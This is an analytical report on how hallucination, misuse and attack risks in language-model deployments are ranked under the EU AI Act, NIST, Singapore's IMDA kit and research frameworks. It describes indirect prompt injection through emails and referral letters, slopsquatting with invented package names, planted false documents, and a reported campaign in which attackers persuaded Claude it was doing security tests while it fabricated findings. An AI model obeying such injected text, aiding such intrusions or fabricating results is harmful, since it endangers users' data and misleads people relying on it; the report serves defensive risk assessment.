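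The Code specifies four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for further risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A further risk counts as systemic if it has the essential features in the Act's definition. The Code lists other features that strengthen the case for treating a risk as systemic, such as harm that spreads quickly, sets off further harm or is hard to reverse.

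For OpenAI, a risk must be instantaneous or irremediable to qualify. Under the Code, speed and irreversibility count in favour of including a risk, but a slow and reversible harm can still be systemic. Hallucination fits the criterion of wide reach, because one model may serve thousands of products. It fits poorly with the requirement that the risk be specific to the most advanced capabilities, since small, old models hallucinate too. A developer could reasonably conclude that hallucination in general isn't a systemic risk, but that false answers from a model used across a whole health service might be.

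The Code lists hallucination in an appendix, alongside bias and unreliable performance, as a model tendency that developers should consider when they look for sources of systemic risk. Hallucination is a possible cause of systemic risk but not one of the four specified risks. For example, a developer assessing loss of control should consider whether an agent might act on a false belief about what its operator has authorised.

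OpenAI has a separate document for legal purposes, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI says it covers the Code's four risks: cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Manipulation is on this legal list, although persuasion is no longer in the Preparedness Framework. The *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently, and that only the legal one depends on how much computing power went into a model. Whether OpenAI treats a risk as severe can therefore depend on the document.

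### High-risk uses under the AI Act

The AI Act also sets rules based on how a system is used, regardless of the model inside it. High-risk uses include sorting job applications, assessing creditworthiness and deciding on access to education, as well as safety functions in products such as medical devices. If one customer uses a model to write a birthday speech and another uses the same model to reject job applicants, only the second use is high-risk.

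Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions, make it resilient to errors and faults, and protect it against attacks such as poisoned training data and manipulated inputs. Hallucination and attack therefore fall under the same article, and neither has priority. The provider of a secure recruitment tool would still break the law if the tool regularly invented gaps in applicants' careers.

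The Act doesn't set a maximum error rate. The appropriate rate depends on the system's purpose, so a provider has to work out how errors lead to harm in that use. This analysis is similar to tracing the conditions that make a hallucination hazardous. The Act also requires human oversight and mentions people's tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for systems that are part of regulated products. Until then, a wrong answer from a recruitment tool comes under older rules, such as those on data protection and discrimination. The refund assistant in the earlier example probably won't be high-risk even after those dates, because customer service isn't on the list.

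### Should small harms count together?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has no entry threshold of this kind. It groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use covers criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks and weapons, while malfunctions include loss of control and reliability failures such as fabricated information. The report reviews evidence for governments, and including a risk in it doesn't trigger any duties. A developer that adds a risk to its own framework, by contrast, may have to hold back a product because of it.

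Supporters of excluding hallucination can argue that each instance does limited harm and that companies already have a commercial reason to reduce it, because people stop using an assistant that keeps misleading them. The market gives developers much less reason to prevent a stranger from building a weapon with a model, because that risk doesn't drive users away. OpenAI sets a high severity threshold so that the gravest risks get attention in proportion to their size, and says its other safety work covers lesser harms.

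The first argument weakens when many people use the same model. Suppose chatbots answer 500 million health questions a year and one answer in 100,000 leads to a death. Those 5,000 deaths would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, though no single conversation would look like a catastrophe. The rate is invented, but a real rate that low would be very hard to detect because doctors rarely ask what a patient read beforehand.

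A defender could reply that the total should subtract the deaths that chatbots prevent. If the same chatbots persuade 6,000 other people to go to hospital in time, they prevent more deaths than they cause, and withholding them would do harm. This is a good reason not to judge a medical chatbot by its errors alone. However, OpenAI's criteria make no such deduction for misuse, so a model that could help build a biological weapon qualifies even if it also helps discover medicines. This difference is defensible where a catastrophe would be too large for any benefit to offset, but then the justification is the size of the worst event more than the total number of deaths.

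Sharing a model can also expose many users to the same error at once. If 1,000 hospitals use the same model, an update that makes it confuse two drugs could affect all of them in the same week, whereas a bad update to one of many different tools would affect only that tool's users. Such an event would come much closer to meeting the fifth criterion than unrelated mistakes spread over time.

The commercial argument works best when the customer bears the loss, notices it and can trace it to the model. Otherwise the company has too little reason to act. In the earlier example, a $50,000 measure that halved the errors would prevent losses of $91,250 a year. If the company bore only $100 of each $500 loss, it would save $18,250 and rationally refuse to pay for the measure, even though the total savings would exceed the cost. The client who lost a court case because of a lawyer's invented citations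 had no influence over the developer. Liability rules or duties such as those in Article 15 can partly correct this weak incentive without a catastrophe threshold.

Agents weaken both arguments because fewer people check their work. Suppose a company's agent takes 10,000 unreviewed actions a day and 1% of them are based on hallucinations. A better model halves that rate to 0.5%, which encourages the company to let the agent take 100,000 actions a day. Mistaken actions rise from 100 to 500 a day, even though the developer can truthfully report that the hallucination rate has halved.

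A rule about how much an agent may do without review would cover this increase, but a limit on the hallucination rate would not. The closest OpenAI's framework comes to such a rule is its research category on long-range autonomy, which concerns models that could carry out something like a cyberattack without human direction. That category doesn't cover an agent that issues refunds all day based on an invented policy.

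## Ranking the risks for a particular use

A threshold set at thousands of deaths doesn't help a company decide what to check first in its own assistant. Several public bodies and researchers hold that no general ranking of risks would help much either, because the same failure can be harmless in one use and dangerous in another. They think the organisation deploying a model has to rank the risks itself, and that a framework can only supply a list of risks and a way of thinking about them.

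The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a list of this kind in July 2024, the *Generative AI Profile* (NIST AI 600-1). Its twelve risks are in alphabetical order, so confabulation, NIST's term for hallucination, comes before information security only because of spelling. The information security entry covers both misuse, such as easier hacking and phishing, and attacks on the AI system itself. Other kinds of misuse, including help with weapons and large-scale disinformation, appear under other entries. An organisation that wants to compare misuse with attack therefore has to split the information security entry.

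NIST suggests actions against each risk and expects organisations to choose among them according to their goals, legal duties and resources. Its broader AI Risk Management Framework doesn't prescribe how much risk an organisation should accept, so two companies could follow NIST's guidance carefully and still rank confabulation and information security in opposite orders.

Germany's BSI likewise advises each organisation to analyse its own risks. Alt and colleagues add that the assessment and the acceptable level of risk will vary with the application and its users. Developers and operators also need their own analyses, because only they can influence many of the risks. A firm that rents a model over the internet usually can't inspect the training data or change the built-in safeguards, so even if it correctly ranks a risk first, it may be able to reduce that risk only by changing how it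 uses the model.

### From a use to its risks

*Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues, 2025) describes how an organisation could work out which risks apply to it. It contrasts two uses: hallucination may matter a great deal when a model summarises web search results, and may not matter at all when it brainstorms for a story. Even with the same low error rate, a model may also be a small risk when it summarises a film review and a large one when it summarises a legal contract.

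Companies used to build a separate model for each problem, such as approving loans or setting an air conditioner, so the risks of the model and of its use were the same. A language model can serve hundreds of uses. Piorkowski and colleagues, who work at IBM Research, therefore look for risks in six places:

| Source of risk | Meaning or example |
|---|---|
| Use case | A broad domain, such as hiring |
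| Use | A specific problem, such as analysing videos of job interviews |
| Context | Who uses the system and where its output goes |
| Data | The text used for training or later adjustment |
| Model | The language model itself |
| Prompt | The operator's instructions and the user's input |

One advantage is that a company can reuse its hallucination assessment of a model when it gives the model another job, and only has to assess the new use and context. But less of the assessment may carry over than this suggests, because in the clinical experiments with GPT-4, changing only the workflow made serious hallucinations much more common.

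To show how their approach could work, the researchers took five risks from an IBM catalogue, including hallucination and prompt injection. Five specialists, one of them a co-author, listed fourteen conditions under which one of these risks might be present. The researchers turned these into questions and sorted them into three questionnaires, for when a company defines the use, chooses a model, and puts the two together. A product manager can answer the earliest questions, but the later ones need a data scientist.

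Their example is a visitor centre that wants an assistant to answer tourists' questions. The project's owner says that people will write the input, that some of them might be malicious, and that they could see the replies. Piorkowski and colleagues would flag prompt injection because of these answers. A data scientist then looks in the model's documentation for evidence that its developer removed hateful material from the training data. If there is none, the researchers would also flag toxic output.

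The questionnaires produce a list of potential risks, but people still have to judge how likely and serious each one is. The researchers treat overall priority as outside the scope of their work.

The wording of the questions also leaves a gap. One question is whether malicious outsiders could both send inputs to the model and see its output. Suppose only a company's own staff use its email assistant. A stranger can send it a message but never sees its replies, so a careful manager would answer no, and indirect prompt injection might go unflagged. That attack only requires getting text in front of the model, so a better question would be whether anyone outside the company can do that by any route.

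### From risks to tests

In *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, Zhou (2026) begins with the risks and works out how to test for each. The framework is for software in fields such as healthcare and finance, and its examples come from an assistant that explains how to use a clinical research platform.

| Risk category | Example of a failure | Main test |
|---|---|---|
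| Factual errors and omissions | The assistant mixes old and current procedures | Compare answers with facts that experts have supplied |
| Harmful or out-of-scope advice | It comments on treatment when it should only explain the software | Ask questions that it should refuse |
| Privacy and security | It repeats confidential identifiers | Plant invented names and record numbers, then try to extract them |
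| Bias and unfairness | It gives large hospitals fuller guidance than small ones | Change one detail of a question and compare the answers |
| Instability under change | It refuses less reliably after a model update | Rerun a fixed set of cases after every change |
| Adversarial and misuse risks | Crafted prompts get round its safeguards | Have people or programs attack it, and keep the successful attacks as tests |

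For example, a clinical trial may require each participant to attend a visit within a certain range of days. An expert writes down the correct range, and software checks that the assistant's answer includes it and doesn't contradict it. A wrong range could lead staff to book the visit on the wrong day and break the trial's rules, even though the assistant gives no medical advice.

Zhou bases the amount of testing on the consequences of failure. Guidance that influences clinical work, or a feature with access to sensitive data, gets extensive tests. A feature that only rephrases documentation can start with a few tests and some monitoring. Switching to another model provider requires the full set of tests, while a small change to the prompt requires only some of them.

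The categories work better for planning tests than for ranking risks. Prompt injection comes under both privacy and adversarial risks, so a team could count it twice in a ranking, though the overlap does no harm when the team is looking for failures. Misuse and attack also share a category. Zhou doesn't prescribe metrics or pass marks. Nobody has yet evaluated the framework across several organisations, so it isn't known whether companies that adopt it have fewer incidents.

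### Singapore's Starter Kit

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) goes further towards setting pass marks. Its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* is voluntary guidance for checking an application before release. Version 1.0, from January 2026, covers five risks without ranking them: false output, biased decisions, undesirable content, leaks of sensitive data, and prompts written to override an application's safeguards. The 2025 consultation draft covered four, according to AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, and IMDA has since added bias. The kit doesn't list misuse separately, but undesirable content includes material that helps someone commit a crime. IMDA aligned the kit with NIST's profile and cites the July 2024 edition.

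An organisation first lists the ordinary ways people will use its application, then checks which of the five risks apply and whether they are serious enough to matter. IMDA's example is a medical chatbot that summarises patients' histories and advises on how urgently they need care. Inaccuracy is a concern in both tasks because the chatbot could invent a condition or suggest the wrong treatment. Bias is a concern in the advice because the chatbot might recommend less care for some groups. Data leakage and adversarial prompts could matter less because only staff use the system.

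That last judgement has the same gap as the IBM question, because people outside the hospital can reach the chatbot if it reads referral letters or messages from patients. IMDA reduces the danger by recommending simple tests even for risks that seem minor, and by treating connections to other systems as a reason to rate severity higher.

IMDA rejects a single pass mark for all applications because a hallucination would probably do little harm in a poetry app but could do a great deal in an immigration screening tool. Each organisation should therefore set its own thresholds, and do so before testing so that it can't adjust them to fit the results. Where no absolute standard exists, it can compare the application with a human doing the same job, a rival product, the underlying model or the application's previous version.

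Some failures get what IMDA calls a hard gate. For illegal content, for example, the application must produce no failures in a benchmark test. A hard gate determines part of the ranking because the developer must fix that failure before release, however rare it is and however well the application otherwise performs.

Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, combines the two kinds of threshold. It has 1,600 test prompts and a default pass mark of 95% safe responses, so an application that answered every prompt once could pass with 80 unsafe responses. The pass mark is below 100% because most users are harmless and no application can resist every clever attack. That is sensible for casual misbehaviour, but an attacker who finds one of the 80 weak points can use it repeatedly. Even a single failure therefore requires investigation if it involves, for example, harmful advice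 that could mislead citizens.

### What companies ranked and tested

CREX, a startup whose software estimates hotels' carbon emissions from invoices and electricity bills, used this approach with guidance from IMDA and the consultancy Deloitte. It ranked hallucination first, because a wrong figure would undermine the reports that customers pay for. It also identified leaks of customers' data and manipulation, such as a prompt meant to produce a "zero-emission" result. CREX expects other AI systems to read its reports and rank hotels by them, so a false figure could affect bookings before a person sees it.

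Changi Airport and its testing partner, Prism Eval, tested the airport's customer service chatbot differently. They chose six categories of bad behaviour, including misinformation, hate and illegal activities. A program then wrote prompts designed to provoke this behaviour and refined them according to the replies. The test measures how well the chatbot resists people who try to make it mislead or offend. To measure how often it sends an honest traveller to the wrong terminal, the testers would also need to ask ordinary questions with known answers.

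The airport's test was part of the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which IMDA and its subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched in February 2025. The pilot matched 17 organisations that had generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that risk assessments depended heavily on how an application was used, with less tolerance for error in a clinical application than in a customer service chatbot. The foundation's main report, *Testing Real-World Generative AI systems* (2025), also found that language models used to grade test results need to be calibrated against human judgement, and that human experts were essential at every stage.

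These findings apply best to applications that people supervise. According to the AI Verify Foundation, 12 of the 17 applications were for internal use, and almost all were already running, mostly with a person checking the output. The pilot therefore provides less evidence about public systems or agents that act alone. IMDA leaves tests for agents to future versions of the kit, though Singapore has a separate governance framework for agents.

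### Three deployments compared

None of these frameworks fully ranks the risks for a particular system. The next table does this for three hypothetical deployments, using four questions. Who relies on the output largely determines whether a false statement matters and whether anyone notices it. What the system can access and what it can do limit the damage, and who can reach the system affects how many people could attack or misuse it.

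| Question | Fiction-writing aid | Clinical summariser | Email agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who relies on the output? | A writer who wants invented material | Doctors who treat patients | The user and everyone who receives its messages |
| What can it access? | The writer's own drafts | One patient's record at a time | The whole mailbox and shared files |
| What can it do? | Show text on a screen | Draft a summary for a doctor to approve | Send, forward and delete messages without approval |
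| Who can reach it? | Any subscriber | Hospital staff, and outsiders whose letters are in the record | Anyone who knows the email address |
| **Highest risk** | Misuse | Hallucination | Attack |
| **Middle** | Attack | Attack | Hallucination |
| **Lowest risk** | Hallucination | Misuse | Misuse |

For a fiction-writing aid, misuse ranks first, because anyone can subscribe and a request for harmful material can look like part of a story. In another version of BSI's example about cats and dogs, the user gets the fake article by claiming to teach English and to need a fictional text for a class. A fiction-writing aid can't treat that excuse as suspicious, because nearly all its users want fiction. Attack ranks second. It could expose a writer's unpublished draft, but the system has access to only one writer's work at a time. Hallucination ranks last because customers want the system to make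 things up.

This order depends on what other tools offer and how novelists use the aid. If free chatbots will write the same harmful text, the aid adds little risk of misuse, and attack could rank first. Hallucination would move up if a novelist used the aid to check facts about living people.

For a clinical summariser, hallucination ranks first because a false statement can change a patient's treatment, and a doctor who wasn't at the original consultation may be unable to recognise it. Attack ranks second because an outsider could distort the summary by hiding an instruction in a referral letter, but the system cannot send the record anywhere. Misuse ranks last because staff who want to abuse a patient's record can already open it.

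If the hospital let the summariser search every patient's record and open web links, attack could rank above hallucination. One successful prompt injection might expose thousands of patients' records, while most false summaries would still affect one patient each.

**The email agent.** Attack ranks first because an attacker needs only to send the agent a message. Alt and colleagues describe an injection that makes an assistant email the chat history from the victim's mailbox. The agent in the table can also read shared files, so it has private information, text from strangers and a way to send data out. Hallucination is probably more frequent but ranks second because its mistakes usually involve a few messages at a time. For example, the agent might attach a contract to an email to the wrong person or delete a thread it has misinterpreted. Misuse ranks last because the user could already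 send fraudulent emails, and the company knows whose account it is.

The operator could reverse the order of the top two risks without changing the model. If a person had to approve every outgoing message and the agent couldn't open links, it would be much harder for an attacker to get data out through an injected instruction. The user would still rely on the agent's summaries, so hallucination might then be the larger risk.

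### Comparing and auditing the orders

Two hospitals could install the same summariser and rank its risks differently. One hospital may have connected the summariser to more records, or may have given the top rank to the risk it already knew how to test. A regulator can't tell which reason applies from the rankings alone. Scoring formulas have serious faults, but an auditor can at least repeat the calculation.

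A ranking is easier to check when it is based on written answers to fixed questions. An auditor can verify whether an agent has permission to send email, even if nobody can measure how likely an attack is. IMDA also tells organisations to record any change they make to a threshold after testing, with the evidence for the change. A record of the threshold from before the tests would show whether a company had lowered it in order to pass.

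Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* describes a proposed international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, which builds on the kit and is meant to make test results reproducible and comparable. With such a standard, a hospital could compare how well two summarisers resist injection, but it would still have to decide whether injection matters more than hallucination for its patients.

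Deployers may also lack the evidence to rank risks at all. A company choosing a model often has only the developer's documentation and public benchmarks, which may not cover its use. It can cautiously flag every risk the documentation omits, but if the documentation omits them all, the company is left with the full list it started with. IMDA recommends no public benchmark for data leakage, because the risk depends on which data the application can access. Each deployer has to build its own test, and Zhou warns that the experts needed to write reference answers and judge borderline cases can become a bottleneck.

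A small company without such experts might do better to start with a general list, such as OWASP's, and change the order where the answers to the four questions give a clear reason to. It could keep prompt injection at the top for the email agent, but it would have good reason to move misinformation there for the clinical summariser, even before measuring an error rate.

A deployer that isn't harmed by wrong answers has a reason to rank hallucination low. An outside tester can challenge that ranking, but only if the deployer lets the tester question which risks it selected. If the contract covers only prompt injection, the test report won't cover hallucination, however good the testing is.

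## How hallucination, misuse and attack affect one another

Scoring hallucination, misuse and attack separately is based on the assumption that each risk has its own causes and remedies. That assumption is wrong often enough to distort a ranking. A security test that covers only prompt injection can miss attacks that begin with a hallucination.

### Invented package names

Programmers build much of their software from packages, ready-made code that they download from public registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). A model that writes code sometimes names a package that doesn't exist. Normally the installation then fails with an error message. But anyone can register an unused name, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads. In slopsquatting, an attacker publishes harmful code under the invented name, so the installation succeeds and the attacker's code runs on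 the programmer's computer.

When an attacker registers a package name that a model has invented, the installation no longer fails with an error message, and the damage grows from a wasted minute to stolen passwords, even though the model hallucinates no more often than before. Scoring hallucination and malicious packages separately misses this danger, though each score is reasonable on its own. An assessor who scored only hallucination would call the invented name trivial because the installation fails, while one who scored only malicious packages might call the risk remote because nobody looks for a package they have never heard of.

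The first large measurement of how often models invent package names is now dated. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen and colleagues (2024) generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. The models invented 205,474 different names.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same programming questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026:

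| Model | Invented share of packages named | Answers with an invented package | Refusals and answers without usable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

The best of these models is level with GPT-4 Turbo, the best of 2024, which had a rate of 3.59%. The large gap between open and commercial models has disappeared, at least at this level of capability. GPT-5.4-mini ranks last by the first measure and first by the second because it often returned no code, and an answer without code can't contain an invented package. Earlier versions of the study gave rates about a fifth higher, mostly because Churilov had counted correct code as hallucinated when a package's import name differed from its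 registered name.

All five models had 104 invented names in common. These are under 5% of the 2,282 invented names in the study, but by Churilov's counts they make up 42% of the times a model named a nonexistent package. An attacker can therefore reach many programmers without registering thousands of names. Registries can defend against this by blocking the most common names. PyPI told Churilov that its existing rules left only 41 of the names on an earlier, longer list open to registration.

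Churilov's list was accidentally public for about six months, which made it possible to test whether publishing such names attracts registrations. By November 2026, people had registered 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, about 1% of each. The test was small and would have detected only a rise to roughly 10% or more. A registration alone doesn't prove an attack, because defenders and researchers also reserve names, but at least one of the new packages carried malware. Another 23 names had hosted malware that the registries removed before the study, and the models still suggested them.

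Two real cases come close to a full attack. In the first, the security vendor Aikido Security traced the invented package name react-codeshift to 47 AI-written instruction files for agents. Someone had added the files to a public code collection in October 2025, apparently without human review. According to the developer site DZone, the name spread to 237 code repositories and agents tried to install the package. Nobody was harmed, because Charlie Eriksen of Aikido had registered the name.

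The second case involves unused-imports, a confirmed malicious package with a name similar to that of a genuine one. Aikido Security found that it still had 233 downloads a week in early February. Aikido suspects slopsquatting but says it can't prove what the attackers intended, since people could also have found the name in old documentation.

### Attacks that produce false output

An attacker can also cause the false answer. DCNews' *Hackerii folosesc sisteme autonome de inteligență artificială pentru atacuri în masă* reports, citing Google's threat researchers, that a group called TeamPCP altered the metadata of open-source packages so that AI tools would recommend malicious ones to programmers. As in slopsquatting, the programmer sees a confident recommendation of a bad package, but here the attacker set out to cause it.

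An attacker can cause a false answer without injecting an instruction. If someone adds a document with a false refund policy to the files that a company's assistant searches, the assistant could quote that policy correctly. In Cossio's terms, the answer would be faithful, because it matches the text the model was given, but not factual, because it is untrue. A hallucination test that compares answers with their source documents would pass it, and a filter for hidden instructions would not flag the document.

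Whether such incidents count as hallucinations or attacks depends partly on how the terms are defined. Cossio lists adversarial attacks twice, once as a form of hallucination and once as a cause of it. If incidents are classified by intent, the planted refund policy is an attack, even if the answer looks like a hallucination to the customer.

Intent doesn't settle the slopsquatting case, though. Nobody intended the invented name, but somebody intended the malware, and removing either would have prevented the harm. In a hypothetical record of 100 incidents, 50 involve only an attack, 30 only a hallucination, and 20 need both:

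| Counting rule | Attack | Hallucination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label each, attack takes precedence | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| One label each, hallucination takes precedence | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Half an incident to each cause | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Every necessary cause counts in full | 70 | 50 | 120 |

Attacks lead by 40 incidents or not at all, depending on the counting rule. Counting every necessary cause in full is the most useful rule, because each number then shows how many incidents would not have happened without that cause. For hallucination, the number is 50. The total exceeds 100 because some incidents count twice, since removing either of two causes would have prevented them. A good record would also give the order of events, since a hallucination that an attacker exploits calls for different remedies from an attack that makes a model say something false.

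### When hallucination gets in a criminal's way

False output can also hinder people who misuse a model. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. It had Claude do an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, after persuading the model that it was helping with legitimate security tests.

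Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made up data. It claimed to have obtained login details, which then didn't work, and presented public information as a critical discovery. The attackers had to check every result, and Anthropic called this "an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks".

The account comes from Anthropic alone. The Stack reports mounting criticism of it, including from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who accused the company of scaring people with "dubious studies". The finding about hallucination is easier to believe than some of the account's other claims, because a company has little reason to invent faults in its own product.

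If errors hold attackers back, a more reliable model should help them. How much it helps depends on whether they can easily check the model's work. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps, and one uncorrected error ruins it. The table shows the chance of completing all 20 steps at two error rates, assuming that errors are independent and that the attacker corrects every error a check catches.

| | 5% errors per step | 1% errors per step |
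|---|---|---|
| No checks | 36% | 82% |
| Automatic checks catch 90% of errors | 90% | 98% |

The better model more than doubles the success rate of an attacker who checks nothing, but adds only eight points for one who checks every step. In hacking, checks are often quick, since an attacker can try a stolen password and see whether it works. In biology, checking advice can take weeks in a laboratory, so a model's reliability could matter more. Wrong answers about materials may be one reason the models helped so little in the randomised trial with novices.

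Evidence from 2026 suggests that hackers have learned to work around models' errors. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the methods used in the 2025 campaign have spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to individuals. In most of the cyber operations it describes, AI carried out or coordinated the work, while people chose targets and reviewed the stolen data. One espionage group had AI agents monitor whether security products detected its malware and rework it until they didn't. This loop corrects the model's mistakes without a person because the security products provide an outside check on each attempt.

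*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public list of reported cases, shows the same trend. AI carried out part of the attack itself in 0 of 27 cases from 2024, 13 of 80 from 2025 and 79 of 177 from 2026 up to mid-November. The list includes only cases that someone noticed and published, so growing press interest could explain part of the rise.

Other observers see limits to how much AI helps attackers. *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that an attacker used agents to steal thousands of login details in under six hours, but that Google had not yet seen criminals run a fully autonomous operation against real targets. In *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks* (Coker, 2026), Selena Larson, a researcher at the security company Proofpoint, says that relying on AI has led attackers into many mistakes, with little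 sign of greater sophistication. These accounts are compatible because AI can let criminals attack more often without making each attack better, and because security companies see different attackers.

More reliable models therefore probably raise the risk of misuse, but this is a poor reason to leave hallucinations in. Hallucinations also mislead doctors, programmers and everyone else with an honest purpose, most of whom check a model's output less carefully than a professional spy does. Developers can hinder criminals more precisely with refusals and account monitoring. When a new model hallucinates less than the old one, risk assessors should review the misuse score, which may have been low partly because the old model often made mistakes.

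### Remedies with side effects

Developers can't always reduce one risk and leave the others as they were. Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, tested whether making a model more truthful weakens its refusal of harmful requests. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model. They first trained a small add-on with wrong answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. This gave them a direction in the model's internal calculations that leads towards false answers. Then they pushed the model the opposite way with increasing strength, and sent it harmful requests from two standard collections, AdvBench and StrongReject:

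| Push towards truth | Accuracy on TruthfulQA | Unsafe replies, AdvBench | Unsafe replies, StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 23.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

At strength 2, the model gained about one point of accuracy, and unsafe replies rose by one or two points. At strength 3, it gained almost six points but answered more than a quarter of the AdvBench requests and two fifths of the others. Two methods other researchers designed to improve truthfulness also increased unsafe replies.

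Mahmoud and colleagues think this happens because some of the model's attention heads, the components that relate words in a text to one another, contribute to both false answers and refusals. Suppressing those heads would therefore reduce both. When the researchers disabled the 20 most important shared heads, refusals broke down. That supports the explanation, although very strong steering can also disturb a model in unrelated ways. Steering the model equally strongly in a random direction would show how much of the effect is specific to truthfulness.

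Ordinary training can have the same side effect. Fine-tuning (further training) on harmless common-sense questions raised Llama's rate of unsafe replies on AdvBench from 0.8% to 9.2%. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another small model, the rate stayed at 0.2%, so developers can't assume that one model's result applies to another.

For the reverse effect, the study offers a comparison of fine-tuning methods designed to preserve refusals. The scores are for TruthfulQA questions with a single true answer, on a different test format from the steering experiment:

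| Method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 34.8 | 47.3 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning without protection) | 33.2 | 43.8 |
| SafeLoRA | 28.6 | 43.5 |
| SaLoRA | 34.7 | 23.8 |
| SAP | 27.5 | 41.0 |
| Mahmoud and colleagues' method | 36.5 | 49.3 |

Protecting refusals reduced truthfulness in some cases but not all. Compared with unprotected training, SaLoRA made Llama slightly more truthful and Qwen far less so. It also damaged Qwen's refusals and general ability, so the Qwen result looks more like a failed method than a trade-off. Mahmoud and colleagues' own method separates the signals for refusal from those for false answers and blocks only changes to refusal. It improved truthfulness on both models, and on Llama it kept unsafe replies at or below 0.6%. If other researchers can repeat this on large current models, the trade-off depends on the method used to protect refusals.

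A high refusal rate doesn't show that a model is safe. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compares 21 models and finds almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often they refuse harmless requests and how often they comply with harmful ones. One model, Airavata, refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones. The correlation is across different models, so it doesn't predict what happens when a developer makes one model refuse more.

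The content of training examples seems to matter. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), models trained only on explanations of why a request is harmful, without a refusal sentence, refused fewer harmless requests and rarely became less safe.

Some remedies for hallucination give attackers a new way to reach the model. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compares defences on eight models. Letting the models look up information before they answered cut the rate of invented Python packages from 24.7% to 11.5%, the best result in the comparison. One method that changes how a model chooses its next word raised the rate to 32.3%. But looking up information also exposes a model to text written by other people, which may contain an attacker's instructions. The danger of such injection is small if the model consults only a closed list of approved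 packages, but considerable if it searches the open web.

Churilov describes a similar problem with a training method that uses the public registry to tell real package names from invented ones. If an attacker has already registered an invented name, the registry lists it as real, and training would teach the model to keep suggesting it. About 1% of invented names were registered within six months, so this should be rare for now.

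### Controls that help against several risks

Controls outside the model usually have fewer of these side effects, because they limit what an error or an attack can do, whatever caused it. Help Net Security's *AI used to help plan the break-in, now it's doing the break-in* (2026) cites a warning from the security company Check Point that agents often have excessive privileges, install new components and trust outside input with little human oversight. OWASP's advice to contain a fooled model also applies to an agent that has installed a malicious package or misunderstood its task. Narrow permissions also slow a criminal with a stolen account. In one case Anthropic investigated, an attacker went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

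A check before an action has to fit the path it is meant to block. Software can easily confirm that a package exists before an agent installs it, but Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, found that half of the hallucinated names their detector flagged already existed in the registry, as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. An existence check would let all of those through. Human reviewers can also miss a bad package. *The Package Your Agent Hallucinated Now Exists — and It's Malicious* (tianpan.co blog, 2026) gives the example of a reviewer who receives 400 lines of working code with one new package name. A list of approved packages is stricter and blocks invented names, lookalikes and most malicious recommendations, but it delays programmers whenever they need something new.

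### Ranking paths and controls

If one control works against several risks, a company that funds controls by category can spend its money badly. Take a hypothetical company with a coding agent and four ways for it to do harm:

| Causal path | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|
| The agent invents a package name and installs an attacker's package | $60,000 |
| A hidden instruction makes the agent send out source code | $100,000 |
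| An altered description leads the agent to a malicious package | $40,000 |
| The agent wrongly believes a backup exists and deletes files | $50,000 |

Attack is the larger category whichever category the company assigns the first path to, so a ranking by category would favor buying an injection filter. Suppose the filter halves the second loss, while limiting the agent's permissions cuts the first three losses by 60% and the fourth by 40%. Suppose also that an approved package list cuts the first loss by 90% and the third by 75%, and that a model that hallucinates half as often halves the first and fourth.

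| Control | Yearly cost | Saving on its own | Saving once permissions are limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited permissions | $50,000 | $140,000 | – |
| Approved package list | $20,000 | $84,000 | $33,600 |
| Injection filter | $15,000 | $50,000 | $20,000 |
| Better model | $40,000 | $55,000 | $27,000 |

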